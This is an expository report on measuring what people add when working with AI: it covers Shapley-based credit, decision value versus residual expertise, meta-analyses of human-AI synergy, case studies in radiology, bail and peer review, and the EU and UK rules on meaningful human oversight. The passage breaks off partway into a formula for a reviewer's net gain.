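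The researchers also adapted SHAP, a method that divides an AI's prediction among its inputs. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, instead divides up the prediction's value to an ideal decision-maker who already has the person's judgement. An input therefore gets credit for helping the AI supply something the person missed, not just for changing the prediction.

In an experiment, 421 people each guessed the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. The researchers used two almost equally accurate AIs, one of which had two extra inputs, disguised so that participants couldn't make sense of them. The researchers estimated that the AI with the extra inputs could reduce participants' error by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other. The actual reductions were much closer, at 6.2 and 6.0 points. Both exceeded the estimates because the estimates assume that people already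 make the best use of what they know, which the participants did not. When the researchers added ILIV-SHAP highlights to the explanations from the AI with the extra inputs, error fell by 6.9 points, compared with 5.9 for ordinary SHAP.

These reductions measure human augmentation, not whether the participants added anything to the AIs.

### Complements and substitutes

The value of a person's information depends on what the AI already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* defines two signals as complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and as substitutes if they are worth less. Values are measured relative to what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with no information, so the signals are complements when the interaction term in the two-player Shapley calculation is positive and substitutes when it is negative.

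A radiologist and an AI who look at the same image are usually substitutes. A physician and an AI can also be complements. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and the physician and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't, with independent errors. After one flag, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two flags, it is 83.1%.

Suppose doctors treat only patients who are more likely than not to have the disease. Using only the physician's signal or only the AI's, they would treat no one, so neither signal has value by itself. Using both, they would treat about 59 people in every 100,000, 49 with the disease and 10 without it. If treating a healthy person and missing a sick one count as equally bad, the two signals together add a net 39 correct decisions. The physician and the AI each have a marginal contribution of 39 and a Shapley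 value of 19.5.

Two signals can be more informative together than separately. In an extreme case, the truth depends on whether two coin tosses match. Either toss alone reveals nothing about it, so an audit that tested each signal separately would make both appear worthless. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) therefore uses the Shapley value to divide credit among the signals. This works only for recorded signals. If a physician's knowledge is useful only in combination with a test result missing from the data, the calculation will underestimate its value.

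### Information that changes no decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) argues that audits of human expertise often measure the wrong thing, because a person's information can make predictions much better without changing what anyone does. Decision value is the expected gain from the decisions that the information would change.

Suppose an AI gives each of 300 patients a 0.40 probability of having a disease, and 120 of them do have it. A radiologist flags 100 of the patients, and 70 of those have the disease. Of the 200 she doesn't flag, 50 have it. Her reading therefore raises the probability to 0.70 for a third of the patients and lowers it to 0.25 for the other two-thirds.

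If the hospital gives one point for each correct decision, it should treat a patient when the probability is above 1/2. With the AI alone, it treats nobody and is right about 180 patients. With the radiologist's readings, it treats the 100 she flagged and is right about 220. The gain is 40 points over 300 patients, or 0.133 per patient.

Now suppose the hospital gives five points for treating a patient who has the disease and one for leaving a healthy patient alone. The threshold for treatment is

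reward for correctly leaving alone ÷ (that reward + reward for correctly treating)

which is now 1/6. The hospital treats everyone at 0.40, and would still treat everyone at 0.70 or at 0.25. The radiologist's readings are worth nothing, although they are exactly as accurate as before. If the hospital deferred to her and left the 200 unflagged patients untreated, its score would fall from 600 points to 500.

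| How the hospital scores decisions | Threshold | Value of her reading per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of correct decision count equally | 1/2 | 0.133 |
| Treating the sick counts five times as much | 1/6 | 0 |
| Leaving the healthy alone counts five times as much | 5/6 | 0 |
| It scores the probability itself, by squared error | None | 0.045 |

Shah and colleagues measure decision value through what they call boundary regret. For one patient, it is the expected reward lost by keeping the AI's original action after learning the person's judgement:

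boundary regret = reward of the best action now − reward of the AI's original action now

With equal rewards, the AI's original action is to leave the patient untreated. If the radiologist flags a patient, treatment is right with probability 0.70 and no treatment with probability 0.30, so the boundary regret is 0.40. If she doesn't, the original action is still best and the boundary regret is 0. A third of 0.40 is 0.133, the same value as before.

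This equality holds for any problem with a fixed list of actions. Shah and colleagues proved it in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and describe it as a form of a classical result in the economics of information. The equality holds because the updated probabilities must average to the original one, just as one-third of 0.70 plus two-thirds of 0.25 equals 0.40. Someone who always keeps the AI's action therefore earns the same on average whether or not they hear the person's judgement, so any gain must come from cases where the judgement would change the action. If no possible judgement would change it, the gain is zero, however much the judgement improves the prediction.

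For the same rewards and the same AI output, average boundary regret equals agent-complementary information value. The chest X-ray study found value in every report partly because it scored probabilities by squared error, as in the last row of the table, which gives some value to any change in the probability. Squared error might suit a report that several doctors will use for different purposes, but it would overstate the value of a review whose only possible results are "treat" and "don't treat".

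For the patients with suspected collapsed lungs, two radiologists had information that the algorithms' shared verdict lacked, but it was almost useless for the decision. The published rates fit a group in which 106 of the 148 patients had a collapse and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 patients but missed 17 collapses, so replacing the algorithms' verdict with hers would gain one correct decision. The second correctly cleared 20 and missed 29. When she saw no collapse, the patient still had one 59% of the time, so an ideal decision-maker who weighed missed collapses and false alarms equally would never change the verdict based on her reading.

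Decision value also depends on which actions are available. In the example with the 1/6 threshold, suppose the hospital can also order a second scan, worth 4 points if the patient has the disease and 0.8 if not. The second scan is slightly better than immediate treatment when the probability of disease is 0.40, but worse when it is 0.70. The radiologist's reading was worth nothing when the hospital had two options, but with three it is worth 0.153 points per patient. An auditor who leaves out an option that doctors use could therefore wrongly conclude that a reviewer adds nothing.

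### Three reward schemes on the same X-rays

Shah and colleagues tested whether residual expertise and decision value differ in practice. They used an AI that classifies X-rays and five radiologists' readings of 500 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Each radiologist checked for five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. For each radiologist, the researchers treated the majority opinion of the other four as the truth.

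They measured residual expertise by how much adding the radiologist's reading improved the probabilities' predictions of the truth. Then they calculated its correlation with boundary regret under three reward schemes. They also looked at the 10% of cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed most.

| Reward scheme | Threshold | Average correlation | Strong disagreements with no decision value |
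|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors count equally | 1/2 | +0.477 | 11.2% |
| A missed disease is five times as bad | 1/6 | −0.051 | 28.3% |
| A false alarm is five times as bad | 5/6 | −0.112 | 97.4% |

With equal rewards, the radiologists' information was usually most valuable where it improved the prediction most. This relationship disappeared with the other two schemes, although the X-rays, the readings and the AI were the same.

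The negative correlation in the last row is weak evidence because it comes from only seven of the 25 combinations. In the other 18, the radiologist's reading never had decision value, so there was nothing to correlate. The 97.4% figure is more informative, but it comes from a scheme that few hospitals would choose because it treats a false alarm as much worse than a missed disease. Under the more realistic scheme in the middle row, most strong disagreements still had some decision value. The correlation of about zero in that row depended on the AI. Across six versions of the AI and eight radiologists, the correlation averaged +0.196 under that scheme, and +0.470 and −0.056 under the other two.

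The researchers then asked which cases a hospital should send to a radiologist if it can afford to review only some of them. One method estimated the boundary regret of each case in advance, by predicting what the radiologist might say and whether that would change the decision. The simplest alternative picked the cases in which the AI's probability was closest to the threshold. Another picked the cases in which the radiologist was likely to improve the prediction most. The table shows the average gain in reward per case when radiologists reviewed a fifth of the cases:

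| How the hospital picks cases | Errors count equally | Missed disease five times as bad | False alarm five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Closeness to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Residual expertise | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
| At random | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

Picking cases by residual expertise was only a little better than picking them at random. Picking them by boundary regret worked best when errors counted equally, but picking cases close to the threshold worked nearly as well. That method doesn't require a model of the radiologist, so a hospital could get most of the benefit just by knowing its threshold.

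Choosing the right cases for review depends on weighting the errors correctly. When the researchers chose cases as though both errors counted equally, but scored the results as though a missed disease were five times as bad, they picked none of the cases that the correct weights would have selected, at any review budget up to a fifth of cases. With a fifth of cases reviewed, the average reward was 0.89, compared with 0.96 using the correct weights.

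The gains were this large partly because the AI was poor. With equal rewards, reviewing half of the cases raised accuracy by 33 percentage points, which is possible only if the AI was wrong on at least a third of all cases. Shah and colleagues also tried highly accurate classifiers of everyday images. Even with equal rewards, about 96% of the strongest disagreements between these classifiers and people had no decision value, because the classifiers' predictions were rarely near the threshold.

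Estimates of boundary regret are also sensitive to errors in the probabilities. In simulations, the researchers distorted one of the probabilities enough to turn 0.40 into 0.64 or 0.20. In some conditions, the method then found decision value in about half of the cases that had none. A hospital whose AI is overconfident could therefore send many patients for pointless reviews.

### What the person could add and what the pair achieves

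Residual expertise, information value and boundary regret all measure what a person could add if someone made ideal use of her judgement, not what she and the AI achieve together. Shah and colleagues call boundary regret a ceiling, and Alur and colleagues regard residual expertise as only a necessary condition for a pair to do better than either alone.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities* reanalysed the judgements of more than 5,000 people who had tried to tell deepfake videos from genuine ones. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of all the information value available, and people's unaided judgements contained about 15%. After people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements contained only about 30%, so more than half of the value in those predictions was missing from the final decisions.

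*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives a formula for such losses. It proves that the benefit a person gets from an AI equals the value of the AI's extra information minus a penalty for misusing it. The proof covers squared error and some similar measures. With the roles reversed, the same reasoning gives

marginal human contribution = value of the person's extra information − penalty for misuse

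provided that the AI's own output is already as good as its information allows. If the AI is systematically overconfident, a person could also help by correcting that, without knowing anything new about the case.

The framework concentrates on one kind of misuse, in which a person treats the AI's advice as independent of what she already knows and so counts the same evidence twice. Suppose a physician bases an estimate on 4 pieces of evidence of equal quality. The AI has 8 pieces, including 2 of hers, and general background knowledge is worth another 4. Later, a better AI has 16 pieces, including all 4 of hers. The framework's formulas give these average squared errors:

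| | AI with 8 pieces | AI with 16 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Ideal combination of both estimates | 0.304 | 0.200 |
| Physician who counts shared evidence twice | 0.312 | 0.222 |
| Value of her extra information | 0.029 | 0 |
| Penalty for misuse | 0.008 | 0.022 |
| Her marginal contribution | +0.021 | −0.022 |

She improves the weaker AI's result despite her mistake, but she has nothing left to add to the stronger AI's result, so her mistake makes it worse. An ideal user would never do worse than the AI, but the framework implies that an AI that keeps improving will eventually do better alone than any person who keeps making this mistake.

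A hospital can't tell from its signed reports alone which part is responsible for a disappointing result. If a radiologist signs every draft unchanged, her reports add no information to the drafts, and all three methods would give her a value of zero whatever she knows. The hospital could ask her to read a sample of scans before she sees the drafts, then apply the same methods to those readings. If the readings have decision value, she knows something useful that isn't reaching the final reports, and a change in the workflow might help. If they have none, better use of the AI can at most stop her from doing harm. To add value, she would need information the AI lacks, such as the patient's history, or a different set of cases to review.

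## Experiments that compare people, AI, and the two together

Residual expertise and decision value describe what a person could add to an AI's work. Experiments measure what people actually add by having people and an AI do the same tasks. The complete design has three arms: the person alone, which gives v(H); the AI alone, which gives v(A); and both together, which gives v(HA). The remaining value, v(∅), is usually the score for guessing.

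MIT Sloan describes a study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people using the AI 69%. Using the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but together they were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone.

Measuring the marginal human contribution, v(HA) − v(A), requires only two of the arms, the AI alone and the person and AI together. Most studies leave out the AI-alone arm and test the person alone instead, which measures augmentation. This omission is strange because the AI-alone arm needs no participants. If the AI gives one recommendation per case, the researchers only have to score the recommendations they have already shown people.

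The AI-alone arm is harder to define when people chat with the AI, because there is no single recommendation to score. The researchers have to write a prompt themselves, and v(A) then depends partly on how well they write it. The experiment overstates the participants' contribution if the prompt is clumsy and understates it if the prompt is expert.

### The average across hundreds of experiments

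*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is the largest collection of these results. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, and AI agents update it as new papers appear. By 26 October 2026, the agents had screened 15,495 records and accepted 420 papers, which described 451 experiments with generative AI. The papers provided 1,955 effect sizes because many experiments measured several outcomes.

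Because the experiments used different scales, the meta-analysis converts each result to Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation

If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 5 points is a g of 0.5.

People with AI did better than people alone by an average g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61), so there was augmentation on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. Only 54 of the experiments also tested the AI alone. Across their 171 effect sizes, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by an average g of 0.35 (interval 0.18 to 0.52), so there was no synergy on average.

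The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, which covered mostly older kinds of AI, found almost the same pattern, with an average g of +0.64 for augmentation and −0.23 for synergy. The two collections share almost no studies. The 2024 meta-analysis included only experiments with all three arms, so all 370 of its effect sizes could be used to test for synergy. AutoAnalysis also includes experiments without an AI-alone arm, and these make up 88% of its experiments.

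On the same scale, the marginal human contribution equals synergy when the AI is at least as good as the person, and is higher than synergy when the person is better. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time, an AI 60%, and the two together 75%. Synergy is −5 points, because the person would have done better alone, but the marginal human contribution is +15 points. A synergy of −0.35 therefore doesn't mean that people made the AI's results worse by that amount.

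AutoAnalysis directly compares the pair with the AI alone as a secondary outcome, but reports no figure for it. For the 2024 collection, MIT Sloan also gives no figure, saying only that people with AI did not do better on average than the AI alone. So the average marginal human contribution in those experiments was not clearly positive, though it was probably less negative than the synergy figure.

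Comparing the pair with whichever member scored higher alone also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage. If the person and the AI are equally good, one will usually score higher by luck, and researchers then compare the pair with that lucky score. This matters most in small experiments where the two are closely matched.

### Why results vary so much

These averages poorly predict results in any particular workplace. About 93% of the variation among the effect sizes reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error. The experiments differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and the averages combine gains in speed with gains in accuracy.

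Vaccaro and colleagues found that augmentation was larger where the AI alone was better than the person alone, as expected, since anyone can improve by copying a better partner. The AI was better mostly in decision tasks, while people and AI performed about equally well at creating things. In the 2024 collection, synergy was positive where people were better than the AI and negative where the AI was better.

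Both augmentation and synergy were greater when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. This supports giving a radiologist her own cases or questions instead of asking her to recheck all of the AI's work. The evidence is only suggestive, because researchers who divide up the work may also choose tasks that are easy to divide. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they regard the findings as ideas to test in future experiments.

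The averages are fairly robust. The loss remains when the eight most unusual experiments are left out, though it shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20. The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high, because gains were larger in small experiments than in big ones, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The AI agents that read the papers could also have made mistakes, although a second agent checked 30 papers and found no errors in the extracted numbers.

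A more serious limitation is that many of the AI systems in the meta-analysis are well behind current ones, because it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which can take a year or more to appear. If v(A) has risen since those systems were tested and people still override the AI as often, their marginal contribution may now be lower.

### Whether participants had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the 2024 result was too pessimistic because of how researchers usually run these experiments. They re-examined all 74 studies behind it. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session without practice and never found out whether they had been right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Only ten studies had conditions in which participants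 learned the correct answer after each case.

| Experimental conditions | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to +0.34 |
| AI explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| AI explanations and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to +0.48 |

The last two rows are subsets of the first two. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when participants had no feedback and a probable gain when they did. Berger and colleagues suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether the AI was right. Otherwise, it may just make a wrong answer more convincing.

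This idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The last row is based on only 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference. Douer and Meyer's factory experiment is also a counterexample, because students learned after every item whether they had been right, and those with poor sensitivity still did worse than the accurate system alone.

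People can learn to recognise the cases in which the AI is wrong, which raises their marginal contribution above zero. They can also learn that the AI is better than they are and follow it every time, which raises their contribution from a negative figure to zero. In three studies with data on individual decisions, Berger and colleagues found that participants gradually learned to align with a better-performing AI when they had useful signals. Aligning with the AI removes a loss, but it doesn't show that the participants added anything to the AI's performance.

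Feedback is also harder to provide at work than in an experiment. A radiologist may not learn whether she read a scan correctly until a biopsy months later, if at all. If she marks a scan as normal and the patient has no further tests, perhaps nobody will ever find out whether she was right. A hospital could give her regular practice on old cases with known outcomes.

### Skill with an AI and skill without one

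The average also hides differences between people. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) used data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI. Some worked with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and others with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

They analysed the answers using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each person's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. Without it, someone who happened to get easier questions with the AI would seem to have benefited from the AI. The table shows the results in percentages and percentage points. The fourth row is the average score of people working alone plus the estimated gain, so it and the rows below it are approximate.

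| | With Llama-3.1-8B | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| AI alone | 39 | 71 |
| Estimated gain over the person alone | 16 | 24 |
| Both together | 72 | 80 |
| Marginal human contribution | 33 | 9 |
| Synergy | 16 | 9 |

Riedl and Weidmann use "AI Synergy" to mean augmentation, the pair's gain over the person alone. With GPT-4o, the pair beat the person alone by 24 points but beat the AI alone, which was the better of the two, by only about 9. Still, both pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, unlike the average pair in the meta-analyses.

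The marginal human contribution was much larger with the weaker AI, although the people were similar and the joint result was worse. A person's marginal contribution therefore depends on the AI as well as the person. If a hospital replaced a good AI with a bad one, its radiologists' marginal contribution might rise while patients got worse reports.

The pairs working with Llama did surprisingly well. If the person's errors and the AI's were unrelated, a pair that always chose the right answer when either had it would score about 73%. The real pairs scored about 72%, even though people rarely choose that well. This suggests that the conversations produced correct answers that neither party would have given alone. In line with this, Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. However, a conversation may also give the AI several attempts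 at a question, so its solo score could understate what it would eventually have produced with very little help.

They then applied a similar analysis to the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's advice and explanations but couldn't reply. The gains came almost entirely from people following the AI when it was right. On every question the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people alone. Participants realised only 21% to 38% of the gain possible from always knowing whose answer to choose. A radiologist who reads a finished draft is in a similar position, so the better results from conversations may not apply to her.

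Riedl and Weidmann also estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with an AI. A model with two abilities predicted people's answers clearly better than a model with one. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.64 among participants who had answered six questions alone, the group with the most precise estimates. Even if the correlation were 0.79, the highest plausible value given the data, 38% of the variation in people's ability to work with an AI would be unrelated to how well they worked alone.

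So a hospital that chose its reviewers by testing them without the AI would pick some of the wrong people. Ranking them by Shapley value would only partly correct this, because half of that value depends on solo performance.

The people who were weakest alone gained the most, and the AI reduced the gap between weak and strong performers by about 59%. To find out what made someone good at working with an AI, Riedl and Weidmann scored participants' messages for signs that they were thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. People who did this more worked better with the AI and got better answers from it, but were no better at solving problems alone. Since nobody trained participants to write this way, it isn't clear whether such training would help.

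### Doctors with GPT-4

A trial with doctors was much less encouraging. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written descriptions of patients and scored their diagnostic reasoning. All of them could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, and so about 14 points higher than those with it.

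The physicians gained almost nothing from using the tool, even though it did much better on its own. They may have trusted it too little, or not known how to use it. The researchers wrote the prompt for the AI-alone arm, while the physicians wrote their own, so part of the 14-point difference may reflect the researchers' skill at prompting. The written cases also gave the physicians and GPT-4 the same information, whereas a doctor in a clinic may learn more by examining the patient.

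### A judge with a risk score

Sometimes an AI-alone arm is impossible because the law requires a person to decide. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied such a case in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to release arrested people without payment or require cash bail. A simple algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns those scores into a recommendation. In 1,891 cases, the researchers decided at random whether the judge would see the recommendation.

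A decision counted as correct if the judge required bail from someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or released someone who would not. This is hard to measure because nobody knows how the people who had to pay bail would have behaved if the judge had released them without it.

Random assignment still lets us compare the judge with and without the algorithm. Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 750, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With it, the judge releases 760, of whom 610 behave well and 150 don't. The number who would behave well if everyone were released is unknown, but it should be about the same in both groups, so the second group must contain about 10 fewer people who had to pay bail unnecessarily.

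In the real data, the recommendations changed some of the judge's decisions but had no detectable effect on their accuracy. The judge disagreed with the algorithm in 30% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in about 25% after seeing it, while the error rate stayed almost the same.

The researchers calculated a range for how well the algorithm would do alone. Where the judge and the algorithm agreed, neither did better than the other. Where the algorithm recommended bail and the judge released the person, the researchers could tell from the records who was right. They could not tell when the algorithm recommended release and the judge required bail, which happened in 7% of cases in the group with recommendations. They got one end of the range by assuming that the judge was right in all of those cases, and the other by assuming that the algorithm was.

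For new violent crime, the algorithm alone made more mistakes than the judge across the whole range. It recommended bail in over a third of cases, although only 5% led to a new violent crime, so it would have required bail from many people who posed no such danger. Its recommendation also accounted for the other two risks. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed hearing. The results were similar whether or not the judge saw the recommendation.

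In Dane County, the algorithm did not improve the judge's decisions, but the judge improved on the algorithm's, at least for violent crime. The hotel review study found the reverse, with the AI improving people's decisions and people making the AI's worse. A study that only compared the judge's decisions with and without the algorithm would have found no effect and missed the judge's positive marginal contribution.

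Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, the same information as the algorithm. It too required bail unnecessarily more often than the judge. A newer model might do better, but it would still have only a short list of facts about each person, while the judge also had the hearing. The researchers used interim data and present the results as an illustration of their method. But their finding about the judge fits the wider literature on courts. *Man and machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews that literature and concludes that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

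### Shapley values from peer reviews

Calculating the Shapley value requires v(∅), the value with neither the person nor the AI, as well as the three arms, and published data rarely allow the full calculation. One dataset that does comes from peer review, in which researchers score papers submitted to a conference. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 75,800 reviews from ICLR 2026, a major AI conference. A program that detects AI-generated text had classified 21% of the reviews as entirely written by AI.

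They tested how well the average human score, the average AI score and the average of all scores predicted which papers the conference accepted. Their measure, known as AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing gives 0.5, which serves as v(∅), and a perfect predictor gives 1. For the 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind, the human reviewers' Shapley value is

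φ_H = ½(0.822 − 0.5) + ½(0.884 − 0.710) = 0.248

The table also shows the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind.

| | At least one of each | At least two of each |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews alone | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| AI reviews alone | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| All reviews | 0.884 | 0.879 |
| Human reviewers' Shapley value | 0.248 | 0.213 |
| AI reviewers' Shapley value | 0.136 | 0.166 |
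| Marginal human contribution | 0.174 | 0.128 |

In the first column, the human reviewers get 65% of the credit and the AI reviewers get 35%. The two kinds of review also show synergy, since together they predict the decision better than either kind alone.

Part of the human advantage comes from having more human reviews to average. Most papers had about four reviews, usually more from humans than from AI. An average of three scores is less noisy than a single score, even if each reviewer is equally good. Among papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the human share of the credit falls to 56%.

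A bigger problem is that the reviews partly cause the decisions they are supposed to predict, because the senior researchers who decide which papers to accept read the reviews first. If they accepted the papers with the highest human scores, the human AUC would be 1 even if the reviewers had chosen their scores at random. If they recognised and ignored the AI-written reviews, those reviews would predict the decisions poorly, however perceptive they were. All the reviews together may predict the decisions best only because the decision-makers read all of them. These Shapley values therefore measure influence at least as much as quality.

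A person submitted each AI review and may have chosen the score before asking an AI to write the text, so these reviews are also not quite an AI-alone arm.

Baumann and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, review 60 of the papers with no person involved. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.15 with the human scores, which Baumann and colleagues describe as weak, but the human reviewers of the same papers had a correlation of only 0.14 with one another. Conference decisions are not much more consistent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) cites two experiments at another conference, NeurIPS, in which separate committees judged the same papers. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

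Kim and colleagues therefore judged the reviews by their content, asking 45 scientists to rate whether each of 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals was correct, important and well supported. On a combined measure, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best human reviewer of each paper. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best human reviewer. Human reviews had done better on ICLR's accept-or-reject decisions, so the choice of v changes which kind of reviewer looks better.

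Even when the best AI reviewer scores higher than every human reviewer, people can still add many points it didn't raise. A single AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a given human reviewer raised. If v is the number of different points raised, a reviewer with 100 points would share 27 of them with the AI. Her marginal contribution would be the other 73, and her Shapley value would be 86.5, because she would also get half the credit for the shared points. This calculation treats every point as valid. It also probably overstates her contribution, because the researchers limited each AI review to five points, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine.

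The AI reviewers also raised points that no human had, which made up 26% of their total. But Kim and colleagues found 21% overlap between two AI reviewers, compared with 3% between two human reviewers. Replacing the last human reviewer with another AI would therefore lose more than the reviewers' individual ratings suggest.

### Where the AI alone still falls short

People may have more to add in longer projects than in short tasks with a clear end, such as reviewing a paper or answering a question. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* describes an experiment in which 288 researchers in 103 teams tried to reproduce the results of published social science papers. Some teams worked without AI, some used it as an assistant, and some gave an AI as little guidance as possible while it did the work.

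The teams without AI succeeded as often as the AI-assisted teams and 57 percentage points more often than the AI-led teams. They also found an average of 0.7 more major errors per team in the papers than the AI-assisted teams did. People therefore added a great deal to the AI's success rate in this experiment, and might have added more than 57 points, because even the AI-led teams had some human guidance. The experiment predates the current models, so the gap could be much smaller today.

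Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested newer models on its own work. In the first round, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the results by the standards they expect of one another. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

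*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes another round that Epoch published in November 2026 with newer models. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models tended to stick with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved these problems.

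This is good evidence that v(A) is still below what a skilled employee produces on such work, so a person could have something to add. It doesn't measure how much, because Epoch didn't test employees working with the models. A person might also need more than 18% of the usual time to finish a report that scored 82%. If the model missed the main finding, correcting its report could take longer than writing a new one.

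## Telling real oversight from nominal oversight

Hospitals and companies often assign a person to oversee an AI because a law or regulator expects it. In Europe and Britain, the rules mostly concern what that person knows and has the power to do. Lawmakers could instead require proof that the person improves the results, meaning that the marginal human contribution is positive.

### What the law requires

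Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, explains that effective oversight includes being aware of the system's limitations and of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Where appropriate, overseers must also be able to disregard, override or stop the output. An amendment has postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties, until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

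Article 14 uses the word "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch and doesn't require anyone to compare results with and without the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* goes further and judges the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. According to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, the law requires meaningful human involvement and a way for the person affected to challenge the decision.

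In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 under this article and another on informing people about the use of their data (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud and permanently remove those whose ratings stayed low (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). The authority's deputy chair said a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber is appealing, and told Sterling that its policies include human reviews (*Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

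The authority's complaint was that Uber lacked adequate review, so the case doesn't settle how much difference a reviewer has to make. Hennis (2026) proposes some tests in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, a commentary published by a training firm. The reviewer should see why the software flagged the person and have the time, training and standing to disagree. She should also reach a different outcome "often enough to prove the route is real". That last test relies on the override rate, which can be very misleading.

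Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. Crick quotes its statement that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough to make involvement meaningful. The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own objective view. Crick adds that they need enough time, and permission to act on that view. The committee's proposals, which include an AI Bill and a new regulator, are recommendations to the government and have no legal force.

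None of Article 14, the Uber decision or the committee's report requires human oversight to have a measured effect. A hospital could therefore satisfy all three by giving a radiologist information, time and authority, and still get worse results than it would without her. Crick cites Green's study of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. Green argues that these policies often rely on people to do things that, on the evidence, they can't do reliably.

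### Counting corrections and spoiled outputs

A reviewer's marginal contribution on yes-or-no decisions is her correct overrides minus her incorrect ones. In terms of error rates, that is

net gain = N × [e × c − (1 − e) × s]

where N is the number of decisions, e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that she catches, and s is the share of its correct outputs that she wrongly reverses.

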